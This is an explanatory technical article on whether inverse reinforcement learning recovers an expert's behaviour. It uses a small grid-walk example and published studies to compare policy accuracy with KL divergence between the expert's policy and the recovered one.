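# Policy accuracy and KL divergence as measures of whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers an expert's behaviour

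## Inverse reinforcement learning and the two policies being compared

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, a helicopter pilot, a mouse or a simulated robot. Researchers call it the expert, even if it is unskilled. The methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the expert could take. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

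Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to copy the expert can accept an inferred reward that misrepresents the expert's preferences, as long as the copy works, but someone who wants to learn what a person prefers can't. Much of the disagreement about how to test IRL comes from this difference in goals.

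One common test is to compute the behaviour that the inferred reward would produce and compare it with the expert's. A very small example is enough to introduce the necessary terms.

### A walk across four squares

A walker on a two-by-two grid starts at the bottom left and lives at the top right. The top-left square is gravel and the bottom-right square is mud. Each square is a *state*, and each step to a neighbouring square is an *action*, so the walker has two actions in every state until the walk ends at home. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Here every step succeeds, but in an exercise from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a drone crosses a grid through a storm, and the wind sometimes pushes it in a random direction regardless of the chosen action. This happens more often near the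 storm's centre.

The *reward* in the walk is −1 for every step and a further −1 for stepping into the mud. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most versions also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The walk is short, so γ can be 1. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) apply the same terms to language models in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, where the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward is missing.

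A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward the walker can expect from taking it and then following a given policy. Here we assume that the walker acts as well as possible after the first action. Home is one step from the gravel or the mud, and that step has a reward of −1. Going up from the start is therefore worth −1 − 1 = −2, and going right through the mud is worth −2 − 1 = −3. On the gravel, stepping home is worth −1, while turning back is worth −3 because the walker must set out again.

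### From behaviour to a recovered policy

An IRL study begins with trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as start, up, gravel, right, home. The researcher then picks a family of candidate rewards, often weighted sums of features. Two features are enough for the walk, one for taking a step and one for entering mud. Both true weights are −1, but the algorithm is not given them.

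According to Gammelli and colleagues, most methods fit the reward by repeating two steps. They adjust the weights so that the reward better explains the trajectories, then recompute the best policy under the new weights, until the weights and the policy stop changing much. The result is the *recovered reward*. Suppose a small sample leads the algorithm to weights of −1 per step and −0.4 for mud. These weights correctly penalise mud but understate how much the walker dislikes it.

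In the last step, a *planner* takes the recovered reward and the transition dynamics and returns the *recovered policy*, written π̂. The evaluator can then compare π and π̂ state by state.

A planner produces the policy that the evaluator scores. The earlier fitting step also has to assume how the expert plans, so that it can infer a reward from the expert's actions. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model. They analyse the behavioural models most common in the literature and add that all of them are much simpler than real people.

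### The planner is a choice

A greedy planner returns the single action with the highest Q-value in each state. From the start, it sends the walker up under both the true reward and the recovered reward, so IRL has succeeded perfectly by this comparison. Under the recovered reward, up has a Q-value of −2 and right has a Q-value of −2.4.

A soft planner returns probabilities:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

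The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side is proportional to the probabilities, so the planner divides each value by their sum. Researchers call this kind of policy *soft-optimal* or *Boltzmann-rational*. The *temperature* τ sets how random it is. With τ = 1, the walker goes up from the start 73% of the time under the true reward and 60% of the time under the recovered reward. This comparison shows an error in IRL's result, although the rewards are the same ones the greedy planner used.

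Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raises the 73% to 98%, and doubling it to 2 lowers the 73% to 62%. At a temperature of zero the soft planner becomes the ordinary reward-maximising one, and at any positive temperature it keeps some randomness, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes. The symbol β means the temperature in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) but its inverse in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

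There is a further choice inside the soft planner, namely which Q-values go into the formula. The numbers above assume that the walker acts perfectly after the first step. A walker who is random now will presumably be random later too, and the *soft Bellman equation* builds that in:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

R(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E averages over where the action might lead, and V is the value of being in a state. Ordinary planning uses the same first line but sets V(s) to the largest Q-value in the state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the logarithm of a sum of exponentials a "soft" maximum. This soft maximum is always somewhat above the largest Q-value because it adds a bonus for the policy's randomness (its entropy).

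On the grid with τ = 1, the gravel square is worth −1 to an ordinary planner and −0.80 to a soft one. The probability of stepping home from the gravel is 88% with ordinary Q-values in the exponent and 81% with soft ones. At the start square, both versions give the more likely step a probability of 73%, because continuing from the gravel is worth as much as continuing from the mud. Skalse and colleagues reserve "Boltzmann-rational" for the version with ordinary Q-values and call the other the maximal causal entropy policy. Other researchers use the terms more loosely, so "softmax expert" may refer to either.

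*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a theoretical justification for the soft planner. The entropy bonus violates the Independence axiom of expected-utility theory, on which the usual reward structure rests. (The axiom requires that an agent who prefers A to B still prefer A when a lottery mixes each of them with the same third option.) Pitis applies the axiom only to the environment's randomness and puts separate conditions on the agent's own choices. The softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation follow from those conditions. The choice between soft and hard planning then depends on whether the agent values being able to choose. In the walk, that value is the extra 0.20 on the gravel square. The evaluator must still decide which planner to use, and data about the reward cannot settle that decision.

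Soft planning is convenient because, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note, a positive temperature makes the optimal policy unique. If mud carried no extra penalty, both routes would be equally good. A greedy planner would then have to break the tie arbitrarily, while the soft planner would give each route a probability of 50%.

The planner used for scoring also doesn't have to match the one used for fitting. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) compares the greedy version of the learned policy with the expert's greedy policy, which discards the fitted policy's probabilities.

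### Why evaluators do not compare reward numbers

The planner is needed because comparing the recovered reward directly with the true one, though simpler, doesn't reliably show whether they produce the same behaviour. Very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and a small difference between rewards can change it. The table gives five reward functions for the walk. The last column uses ordinary Q-values and τ = 1.

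| Reward function | Start, up | Start, right | Gravel, home | Gravel, back | Mud, home | Mud, back | Greedy choice at start | Soft probability of "up" at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | up | 73% |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie | 50% |
| Doubled | −2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | up | 88% |
| Shaped | +4 | −2 | −6 | −6 | −1 | −1 | up | 73% |
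| Cheap mud | −1 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | right | 48% |

The all-zero reward is a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning. It makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any greedy expert. Soft planning rules it out here, since a walker who goes up 73% of the time is not indifferent between actions.

Doubling every Q-value does not change the greedy policy. It changes the soft policy in the same way as halving the temperature, because the soft policy depends only on the ratio Q/τ. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a walker has strong preferences and a high temperature or weak preferences and a low temperature.

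The shaped reward looks nothing like the true one and yet changes no policy at all, greedy or soft. It comes from *potential-based shaping*, which picks any number Φ(s) for each state and replaces the reward by

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The table uses Φ = 5 for gravel and 0 elsewhere. The walker gains 5 on stepping onto the gravel and loses 5 on leaving it, so the total for any walk home is unchanged. In general, shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), which changes neither the ranking of the actions nor their softmax probabilities. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* introduced shaping in 1999 and proved that positive rescaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy. It also proved that any other change may alter the optimal policy unless we make further assumptions about the decision process.

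Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping when the task never ends. When the task can end, adding a constant can change which policy is best. If we add 2 to each true reward in the walk, pacing between start and gravel forever earns more than going home. This is why Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero in terminal states. They also describe another source of ambiguity. When outcomes are random, moving reward from one possible next state to another doesn't affect the policy as long as the average reward stays the same.

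How large is the family of rewards that fit? For a soft-optimal expert the answer follows from the two lines of the soft Bellman equation. Softmax probabilities satisfy Q(s,a) − V(s) = τ ln π(a|s), and substituting this into the first line gives

R(s,a) = τ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

V can be any function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, when the dynamics are fixed, only rewards of this form lead to the given policy. The walk has six reward numbers, and the policy puts three constraints on them (one probability per square), which leaves one free number for each square. Setting V to zero everywhere gives a reward of τ ln π(a|s). This reward is −0.31 for going up from the start and −1.31 for going right. It reproduces the expert's soft policy exactly, even though it has no term for mud or distance.

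Such a reward is harmless as long as the environment doesn't change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that, with the dynamics and discount factor fixed, every reward in its compatible family yields the same difference in value between any two policies. Exact recovery matters when the dynamics or discount factor change. If the gravel and the mud swap places, a walker with the true reward switches to going right, while a planner with the log-probability reward still favours going up, now into the mud.

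The "cheap mud" row shows the opposite failure. Its reward differs from the true reward in only one of six entries, by 1.1, but it sends the greedy walker the other way. A distance between reward tables would still rank it well ahead of the shaped reward. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a naive comparison of reward values meaningless for this reason. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) likewise recommend comparing the behaviour that the rewards generate, but they also object that a mismatch in a single crucial state can ruin a task while barely changing the result of a policy comparison.

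### Experts in simulation and experts on record

Comparing the two policies requires access to both, which is easy in a simulated study. The researcher defines the true reward, runs a planner to get π, samples trajectories from π, gives only those trajectories to the IRL algorithm, and then compares π̂ with π in every state. For example, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) uses the true reward and dynamics to compute the expert policy numerically, then scores the recovered policy by both KL divergence and the difference in expected return.

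Recordings of people and animals show only the actions they took, so the expert's policy is unknown. In ten passes through the start square, for example, a walker might go up seven times and right three times. A walker who goes up 73% of the time could easily produce that record, but one who picks either direction with equal probability has about a one-in-six chance of going up seven or more times. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) therefore replaces the unknown expert policy with the log-probability that a model gives to the observed actions.

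Animal studies have used other checks. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) models how meerkats move among ten zones of a habitat. The true reward is unknown, so the paper compares how often real and simulated animals pass between zones. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models mice exploring an arena freely, with ten types of movement as states, and finds a modest correlation of around 0.3 between the average inferred reward and average dopamine measurements. It is rare to check the inferred reward against data other than behaviour in this way. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tests its method first on simulated tasks with a known reward and then on mice.

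When the true policy is available, the recovered policy can be compared with it using policy accuracy or KL divergence. Policy accuracy is the weighted share of states in which both policies have the same most probable action. KL divergence measures how much lower the recovered policy's log probabilities are than the expert's, averaged over the expert's choices. For the walker whose dislike of mud was estimated at 0.4, policy accuracy is perfect but KL divergence is above zero.

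Defenders of policy accuracy hold that IRL should recover the ranking of actions, and that the exact probabilities depend too much on the temperature. Defenders of KL divergence reply that a stochastic expert's policy consists of those probabilities, so a test that ignores them discards most of the evidence. A third group would use neither measure, and instead asks how much true reward the recovered policy loses, or whether the recovered reward still works when the environment changes.

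## The case for counting matching actions

In symbols, the weighted share of states in which the two policies agree is

policy accuracy = Σₛ w(s) · 1[argmax π(·|s) = argmax π̂(·|s)]

Argmax gives the action with the highest probability, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w(s) add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. With equal weights, it is the fraction of states in which the two policies would choose the same action if both acted greedily.

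Several scores go by this name or a similar one. Suppose a record contains ten walks across the grid, seven over the gravel and three through the mud, in which the walker never turns back. This gives 20 state-action pairs, with ten at the start, seven on the gravel and three in the mud. The table shows the scores for two recovered rewards from the earlier examples. One sets the mud penalty too low, at 0.4, and the other is the "cheap mud" reward, which sends a greedy walker the wrong way at the start.

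| Version of the score | Mud penalty of 0.4 | Cheap mud |
|---|---|---|
| All states, equal weights | 100% | 67% |
| Visited states, weighted by number of visits | 100% | 50% |
| Demonstrated state-action pairs | 85% | 65% |

The first two versions compare the recovered policy with the expert's policy. The third, which Arora and Doshi call learned behaviour accuracy, compares the recovered policy with what the walker did on each occasion. It needs only the record of the walker's actions, but if the walker sometimes goes right, the score stays below 100% even when the recovered policy is perfect.

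*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2025) uses the visited-state version, under the name "state-level action alignment", on two-player poker and three standard control tasks. The poker records come from online games, where a player who folds never shows their cards. The data therefore contain no folds, so the poker score covers only calls, raises and checks.

It also matters which policy the evaluator scores. Silue and colleagues' method, Hybrid-AIRL, builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's. Hybrid-AIRL also trains the policy to copy the expert's actions directly, so the policy may match the expert often even if the reward is wrong. The evaluator can avoid this problem by planning a new policy with the recovered reward and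 scoring that policy instead. Silue and colleagues do something similar when they train new poker agents on the learned rewards and play them against an agent trained on the game's own payoffs. The agent trained on the Hybrid-AIRL reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, while the agent trained on the plain AIRL reward lost 693 thousandths.

### Reasons to count

Policy accuracy depends only on which action ranks first, so doubling the reward or planning at the wrong temperature doesn't change the score. Strong preferences can't be distinguished from a low temperature by behaviour alone, so it seems reasonable not to penalise a recovered reward if the method mistakes one for the other.

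This independence is exact only when the planner uses ordinary Q-values. In the soft Bellman equation, the temperature also affects the Q-values through the bonus for future randomness, so it can change which action ranks first. Suppose one action is worth −2 and leaves no further choices, while another is worth −2.5 and leads to a choice between two equally good actions. The soft planner adds τ ln 2 to the second action's value, so that action is worth −1.81 and ranks first at τ = 1, but is worth −2.15 and ranks second at τ = 0.5.

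Ignoring scale is especially useful when an evaluator compares planners that look different distances ahead. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) fit rewards at many discount factors and report the state error count, which is the number of states where the resulting policy's action differs from the expert's. Dividing this count by the number of states and subtracting the result from 1 gives policy accuracy with all states weighted equally. Their tasks are two gridworlds, with 100 and 225 states, and two "objectworlds", where the reward depends on nearby objects. The true discount factor is 0.99, but a smaller one gives the fewest errors in all four tasks. They attribute this to overfitting, since a longer horizon allows more distinct optimal policies and so makes it easier to overfit a small set of demonstrations.

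Xu and colleagues also use the mismatch count to choose the discount factor without knowing the true reward. They fit on 80% of the expert's data, count mismatches on the other 20%, and keep the discount factor with the fewest. This does about as well as choosing with access to the expert's action in every state. A score based on soft probabilities would be harder to use here, because values grow with the discount factor. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the same temperature would have a different effect at each. Their theorem, however, bounds the loss of value, and the mismatch count is only a proxy for that loss. The experiments show that a shorter horizon gives choices closer to the expert's, but they support the claim about value only if fewer mismatches also mean less lost value.

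Counting also has a theoretical justification when the expert always acts optimally. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the set of rewards compatible with such an expert depends on which actions the expert takes, not how often. If a walker is indifferent between two routes and takes one of them 90% of the time, that frequency carries no information about the reward. A score based on probabilities would still penalise a recovered policy that splits evenly between the routes. The argument does not extend to a soft-optimal expert, who takes every action with some probability.

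The most practical reason to count matching actions is that many users will run the recovered policy greedily. If the greedy actions match in every state, the expert's greedy policy and the recovered one are identical, so they earn the same under any reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the related result that a policy with high regret, meaning it earns much less than the best policy, must choose a poor action in at least one state.

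Running a policy greedily, so that it always takes its most probable action, can change its results considerably. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, study people who cross a simulated road on foot or overtake cars on a simulated highway, with five possible actions in each task. They train one model simply to copy the pedestrians. Its success rate is 13.6 percentage points below the participants' when they sample its actions, but 7.5 points above when they run it greedily.

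The same experiments show the advantage of a bounded score. Standard AIRL correctly predicts 54.9% of the pedestrians' actions in episodes that Kim and colleagues kept out of training. But its average negative log-probability on those actions is 15.67, while uniform guessing among five actions would give ln 5 = 1.61. Standard AIRL is therefore much better than guessing on accuracy but much worse on log-probability, probably because its policy gives almost no probability to some actions that people took, and each of these greatly raises the average. The model can still be used to predict the single most likely action but not to estimate probabilities, a limitation that policy accuracy doesn't detect.

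### An early comparison

The measure was already in use in 2012, when *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scored three algorithms by the share of states in which their greedy actions matched the expert's. GIRL adjusts the reward to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. Policy Matching minimises the squared difference between the learned policy and the expert's, and MWAL is designed to reproduce the average features of the expert's trajectories. The paper also recorded how much true reward each learned policy collected.

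Two of its tasks are gridworlds with five actions (four moves and staying put). In one, a narrow passage leads past a pit to a corner with a slightly better reward. In the other, the agent must reach a goal without stepping off the paths. The paper argues that the more common random gridworlds are too easy, because an algorithm can do well just by finding the goal. In the narrow passage, with full gradients, all three algorithms collected more than 0.95 in reward, compared with 0.996 for the expert. GIRL did best on both measures and collected 0.987. MWAL failed on both grids when it used a one-step approximation of the gradient, which takes less computation.

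The two measures came apart in a third task, a sailing simulator with eight possible moves and shifting wind. The expert's total reward there is −11.76. These are four of the nine results, each averaged over ten runs:

| Algorithm | How it computes the gradient | States matched | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIRL | policy held fixed | 93.91% | −11.76 |
| Policy Matching | one step | 93.91% | −416.44 |
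| Policy Matching | full | 90.90% | −1,630.48 |
| MWAL | policy held fixed | 85.43% | −395.45 |

GIRL and one version of Policy Matching matched the expert's action in the same share of states, but only GIRL sailed as well as the expert. MWAL matched the expert in fewer states than either version of Policy Matching but lost less reward than both. According to the paper, most of the lost reward came from a few moves against the wind.

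The paper also warns that some mismatches don't reduce reward, because a state can have more than one optimal action. GIRL chose a different action from the expert in about 6% of states and still collected as much reward. Equally good actions would explain this, although the boat may also have rarely entered those states.

### Ties

Software usually breaks a tie by returning whichever tied action comes first in its list, which can produce false matches. The all-zero reward is uninformative because it makes every action in the walk equally good, so the order of the list determines which actions the planner takes. If the order is up, right, down, left, the planner goes up from the start, right from the gravel and up from the mud. That matches the expert in all three states and scores 100%. If we reverse the list, the planner goes right from the start and turns back from both the gravel and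 the mud, which scores 0% with the same reward.

Ties can also produce false errors. Suppose the true reward has no mud penalty, so both routes are equally good, and the software lists "up" as the expert's action. A recovered reward with a spurious penalty of 0.01 for gravel makes the walker go right instead. Accuracy falls to 67%, but the walker still earns the same total under the true reward.

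The remedy is to score against the whole set of optimal actions. Let A\*(s) be the set of actions with the highest true Q-value in state s, and Â(s) the set with the highest Q-value under the recovered reward. The score for the state is then

|Â(s) ∩ A\*(s)| / |Â(s)|

This is the probability that the recovered policy takes an optimal action if it breaks its own ties at random. Without ties, it equals ordinary policy accuracy. The harmless detour through the mud now scores 100%, and the all-zero reward scores 50%, the same as random choice, regardless of the order of the list. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also counts an action as correct if its Q-value equals the best one.

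A stricter version gives credit only if every action in Â(s) is also in A\*(s). *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) gives a reason for this strictness. A recovered reward can make many other policies optimal alongside the expert's, and those policies may do poorly under the true reward. The strict version gives the all-zero reward a score of 0%. Giving credit for any overlap would be a mistake because the all-zero reward would then score 100%.

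Planners compute Q-values with limited precision, so an evaluator has to treat actions as tied when their Q-values differ by less than a small tolerance. The tolerance is in units of reward, so the count of matching actions can depend on the scale of the reward, which counting otherwise avoids. Setting the tolerance to a fixed fraction of the range of Q-values is safer than using a fixed number.

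Tie-aware scoring also requires the true Q-values, or at least the full set of optimal actions, because a deterministic expert's policy gives only one action per state even when others are equally good. In their theory, Xu and colleagues consider only rewards with a single best immediate action in each state, but in their gridworlds only a few goal squares carry a reward. On an open grid, two moves can be equally good when the goal lies diagonally ahead, so some of the errors they count may be harmless.

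### What a score has to beat

If the expert has one best action in each state, a policy that chooses at random among |A| actions matches the expert in 1/|A| of states on average. That is 50% in the walk, 20% in the gridworlds with five actions and 12.5% in the sailing task. If some actions are unavailable in some states, this chance baseline should average over only the permitted ones. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), which applies IRL to Arctic shipping, does this for log-probabilities and reports a chance level of −1.90, equivalent to guessing among about 6.7 equally likely moves.

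Random choice is often too weak a baseline. If the expert takes the same action most of the time, a program that always predicts the most common action can score very well without any model of the expert's goals. The held-out results of Kim and colleagues show how much difference this makes. Their method extends AIRL by letting the planner look further ahead in some states than in others.

| Predictor | Pedestrian crossing | Highway |
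|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Always the commonest action | 41.4% | 79.4% |
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| AIRL with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct copying, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the crossing, both reward-learning methods are clearly more accurate than a baseline that always predicts the most common action, walking forward. On the highway, participants left the controls alone in 79.4% of time steps, and both methods do worse than a baseline that always predicts this. We can rescale accuracy as (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline), so that 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. The varying-foresight method then scores 0.40 on the crossing and −0.37 on the highway, even though its raw accuracy is lower on the crossing (64.7%) than on the highway (71.8%).

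Direct copying's higher accuracy on the highway task does not show that it models the drivers better. Kim and colleagues also test a simple rule based on the time left before a collision, and it has the same accuracy, 79.4%. When they let that rule drive, its rate of overtaking every car differs from the participants' by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The participants' own rate is 14.6%, so the rule apparently almost never finishes the task. The varying-foresight method is less accurate, but its driving is closer to the participants' on this measure, with a gap of 11.9 points.

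### What the count leaves out

Policy accuracy ignores how much more likely the top action is than the others. The true soft policy goes up from the start 73% of the time. A recovered policy that goes up 51% or 99% of the time counts as a full match, but one that goes up 49% of the time counts as a complete miss. A very small change in the recovered reward can therefore change the score by a state's full weight, while a large change may not affect it at all.

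The order of the remaining actions doesn't affect policy accuracy either. Suppose a driver approaching an obstacle prefers braking to swerving, and strongly prefers either to accelerating. A recovered reward that ranks braking first and accelerating second still gets full credit. The error changes the driver's behaviour only if the brakes fail, or if the policy samples actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ) and so sometimes accelerates.

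Finally, policy accuracy counts all mismatches in equally weighted states the same, however much true reward they lose. The walker loses 1 unit of true reward by going through the mud and 2 by turning back from the gravel, but each mismatch lowers the score by a third.

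## The case for KL divergence from the true policy

KL divergence uses the probabilities that policy accuracy ignores. In a single state it is

KL(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π̂(a|s)]

The logarithm compares the two policies' probabilities for an action, and the factor in front weights that comparison by how often the expert takes the action. Actions the expert never takes add nothing to the sum. The overall score is the weighted average over states, Σₛ w(s) KL(s). A perfect score is zero, and the score has no upper limit. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

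With τ = 1, the walker at the start square goes up with probability 0.731 and right with 0.269 under the true policy. Under the recovered policy, whose reward sets the mud penalty at 0.4, it goes up with probability 0.599 and right with 0.401.

up: 0.731 × ln(0.731/0.599) = 0.146

right: 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.401) = −0.108

KL = 0.146 − 0.108 = 0.038 nats

On the gravel and in the mud, both rewards give the same Q-values, so the KL there is zero and the average over the three squares is 0.013. The table gives the same calculation for other rewards from the earlier examples.

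| Recovered reward | Start | Gravel | Mud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mud penalty of 0.4 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Cheap mud | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| All zero | 0.111 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.256 |

The all-zero reward has the worst KL divergence, and that score, unlike its policy accuracy, doesn't depend on how the software breaks ties. The policy from the cheap-mud reward favours the wrong route at the start, but its KL divergence is still better overall than the all-zero reward's because it leads the walker home from the other two squares.

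These numbers also measure how easily an observer could tell the two policies apart. Each time the walker leaves the start square, the true policy's log-probability for the chosen step exceeds the recovered policy's by 0.038 on average. After 78 such steps, the expected total is about 3 nats, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the true policy. For the cheap-mud reward, the expected total would reach that level after 22 steps.

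### What a low score guarantees

KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical in every state that has positive weight. This follows from the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the actions that the expert sometimes takes,

−KL(s) = Σₐ π ln(π̂/π) ≤ Σₐ π(π̂/π − 1) = Σₐ π̂ − 1 ≤ 0

Both inequalities become equalities only if π̂ = π for every action.

Zero KL therefore narrows down the possible rewards much more than perfect policy accuracy does. If the expert is soft-optimal at a known temperature and KL is zero in every state, the recovered reward must belong to the family that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* described, which has one free number per state. Rewards outside that family can also produce perfect policy accuracy, such as the one with a mud penalty of 0.4.

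A low KL divergence limits the error even when it isn't zero. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning diffusion models, uses a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence is below δ, no probability can be off by more than √(δ/2). For the walker at the start square, the limit is √(0.038/2) = 0.14, and the actual error is 0.13.

### The quantity that fitting minimises

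Suppose that an algorithm chooses π̂ to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. With unlimited data from a state, it would minimise the average of −ln π̂(a|s) over the expert's choices, and that average splits into two parts:

−Σₐ π ln π̂ = −Σₐ π ln π + KL(s)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the expert's policy, which does not depend on π̂, so minimising the left-hand side is the same as minimising KL. At the start square, the values are 0.6206 = 0.5822 + 0.0384. Only the KL from the true policy to the recovered one has this relation to likelihood, because the average is over actions that the expert took.

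KL divergence isn't automatically a good test of what IRL is for just because a fitting method minimises it. It may also favour methods that fit by maximum likelihood. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, also maximises their average log-probability, as Sun and van der Schaar set out, but it never infers a reward. So, as with policy accuracy, the evaluator should score a policy planned with the recovered reward.

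For IRL there is a closer connection. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a formulation that underlies maximum causal entropy IRL, in which a policy's score is its total reward plus τ times its entropy. For each candidate reward, the method computes how far the expert's score falls short of the best possible one. It then picks the reward with the smallest shortfall. They show that this shortfall is a KL divergence in disguise:

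shortfall of the expert under the recovered reward = τ × trajectory KL

Trajectory KL compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, and it equals the sum of the per-state KLs along the expert's path, averaged over paths.

The proof starts from the soft-optimal policy, which satisfies τ ln π̂(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). When we sum this along a trajectory, the next state's value, which is part of Q, cancels on average with the V subtracted at the next step. This leaves the total recovered reward minus the value of the starting state. Averaging over the expert's trajectories and subtracting the expert's log-probabilities then gives the identity.

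We can check this with a single choice by the walker between two outcomes with recovered rewards of −2 and −2.4, with τ = 1. The best achievable score is the soft maximum, ln(e⁻² + e⁻²·⁴) = −1.487. The expert picks the first outcome 73.1% of the time, so it averages −2.108 in reward and has an entropy of 0.582, for a score of −1.525. The shortfall is 0.038, the same as the KL divergence computed above.

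A fitted model's *excess risk* is its expected loss, or risk, minus the lowest risk that any model in the family could achieve. The excess risk of entropy-regularised IRL is τ times the excess trajectory KL. If some reward in the family reproduces the expert exactly, the lowest achievable KL is zero, so the excess KL equals the KL. The identity for excess risk requires the expert's entropy to be finite, which always holds with finitely many actions but fails for a deterministic expert whose actions are continuous.

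### How fast it falls

The same paper proves that the excess trajectory KL falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Earlier guarantees for IRL gave a rate of 1/√n. Cutting the excess to a tenth takes ten times as many trajectories at the new rate, compared with a hundred times as many at the old one.

The result requires the reward to be a weighted sum of d bounded features, with bounded weights, and changing the weights in any direction must change the soft-optimal behaviour. The trajectories must be independent and of a fixed, finite length, and the number needed rises as the temperature falls. The planner must have access to the dynamics. The expert doesn't have to visit every state or be soft-optimal for any reward in the family. If no reward in the family fits the expert, the KL approaches the lowest value that the family allows instead of zero.

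In the best case, where the dynamics are deterministic and the reward family contains the right reward, the expected trajectory KL is roughly d/(2n) for d reward weights and a large number n of trajectories. With two weights and 100 trajectories, that is about 0.01 nats. Random dynamics can make the constant larger than 1/2.

Under the same assumptions, the squared error in the reward weights also falls as 1/n, if each direction of error counts according to how strongly it affects behaviour. This supports KL as a test of IRL because it ties the score to the reward that the method was supposed to find. But the support is theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write that empirical work is needed to see how the results translate to practical problems. The link also holds only for reward errors that affect behaviour.

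### Which policy comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version defined above, from the true policy to the recovered one, is often called forward KL. Reverse KL swaps the two policies, so its average is weighted by the recovered policy's probabilities. For the walker at the start square, forward KL is 0.038 and reverse KL is 0.041. The choice of direction matters mostly when the fit is poor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, near the best-fitting reward, the two directions agree up to a constant factor when they compare the recovered policy with the best policy in the family.

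| True policy goes up | Recovered policy goes up | True to recovered | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 99.9999% | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the top two rows, the recovered policy almost never takes a route that the expert takes half the time. Forward KL grows without limit as the recovered policy's probability of taking that route approaches zero, while reverse KL never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69. In the bottom row, the recovered policy has added a route that the expert almost never takes, and reverse KL gives the larger penalty. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) offers the mnemonic that forward KL accounts for the full range of the target's options, and reverse KL can restrict it.

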